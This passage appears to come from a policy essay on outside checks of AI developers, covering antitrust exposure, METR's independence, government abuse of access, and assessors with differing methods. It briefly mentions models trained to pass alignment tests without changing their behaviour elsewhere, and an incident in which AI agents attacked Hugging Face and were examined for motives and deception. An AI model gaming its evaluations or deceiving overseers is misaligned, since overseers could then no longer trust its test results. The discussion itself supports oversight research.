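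Joint rules can also expose AI companies to antitrust claims. In September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. In a US Chamber of Commerce survey in November, most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

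Outside checks avoid much of the risk to competition that arises when rival developers agree on what to release or when. Each developer can sign its own contract with an assessor, and a law that binds all of them is not an agreement between them. An assessor who works at several companies could still carry commercial information from one to another. Anthropic's rule that METR's embedded team must keep its work from the rest of METR protects competition as well as secrets, but makes it harder for METR to notice that two companies have the same fault.

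### Capture and political pressure

Assessors can come to share the outlook of the people they assess. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, and ties that would probably disqualify a financial auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

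The criticism of METR's authority is correct, and Amodei's comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners represent a government that can act on their findings. The criticism of its independence needs more qualification, because METR has published conclusions that embarrassed both Anthropic and OpenAI, which a captured assessor would be unlikely to do. But METR needs invitations to do this work, and its researchers admitted during the OpenAI investigation that concern about discouraging future invitations affected some of their decisions. A legal right of entry would remove that pressure.

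Legal power doesn't guarantee that an examiner will be firm either. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's review. They had seen many of the problems but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough. Publishing serious warnings that remain unresolved after a set period would put pressure on the examiner as well as the company.

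Governments can also abuse their access. An official who can hold back a model without giving reasons could punish a company that criticised the president or favour one that donated money. The order to withdraw Anthropic's models does not prove such a motive, but secrecy makes one hard to rule out. Written criteria, published reasons and a right of appeal to a court would make abuse easier to detect. Separating the people who test a model from those who decide what to do about it would also help, as would giving the testers fixed terms so that a politician could not dismiss them for an inconvenient result.

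### Several partial observers

An outside assessor can also share the developer's blind spots. Cotra calls the science of how humans might lose control of AI "nascent" and says no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. An auditor who relies on the same alignment tests as the developer may therefore be misled too, for example if training has taught the model to do well on those tests without changing how it behaves elsewhere.

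A final, neutral authority would not solve this, because it would have to use some method of its own, and any chain of checkers must either end with one that nobody checks or return to an earlier one. But a check can be useful without being neutral or final. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* lists protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outsiders. For that purpose, it matters more that outsiders examine things the company does not than that they have no interests of their own.

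A less skilled outside reviewer can be more useful than a highly skilled one if their approach differs from the developer's. Suppose a model has 100 serious faults and the developer's own review finds 70. A highly skilled assessor with the same training and methods also finds 70, but 65 are the same ones, so 25 faults remain undiscovered. A less skilled reviewer with a different approach finds only 40, but the developer missed 20 of those, so only 10 remain. A regulator that hires only people who once worked for AI developers may gain expertise but lose much of the benefit of a different approach.

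The Hugging Face attack is a real example. OpenAI's staff looked for faulty software and weak security, Hugging Face looked for an intruder, METR looked for the agents' motives, and California looked for deception and legal liability. Each had its own interests, and Hugging Face and California had obvious reasons to think badly of OpenAI, but together they gave a fuller account than any one could have alone.

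Observers with different interests will also raise more false alarms, and a company's rivals or opponents in court may exaggerate. Someone has to be able to check their claims against the evidence, so Cotra wants developers to publish more of it instead of relying on a trusted assessor's judgement. Redactions are most harmful when claims are disputed, because if METR and Anthropic disagree about a passage that Anthropic has removed, nobody else can judge who is right.

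The choice of assessors matters for the same reason. Anthropic is in early discussions with Hugging Face about becoming one of its evaluators. Hugging Face has less experience than METR in testing models for hidden goals, but it knows what an attack by AI agents looks like to the target.
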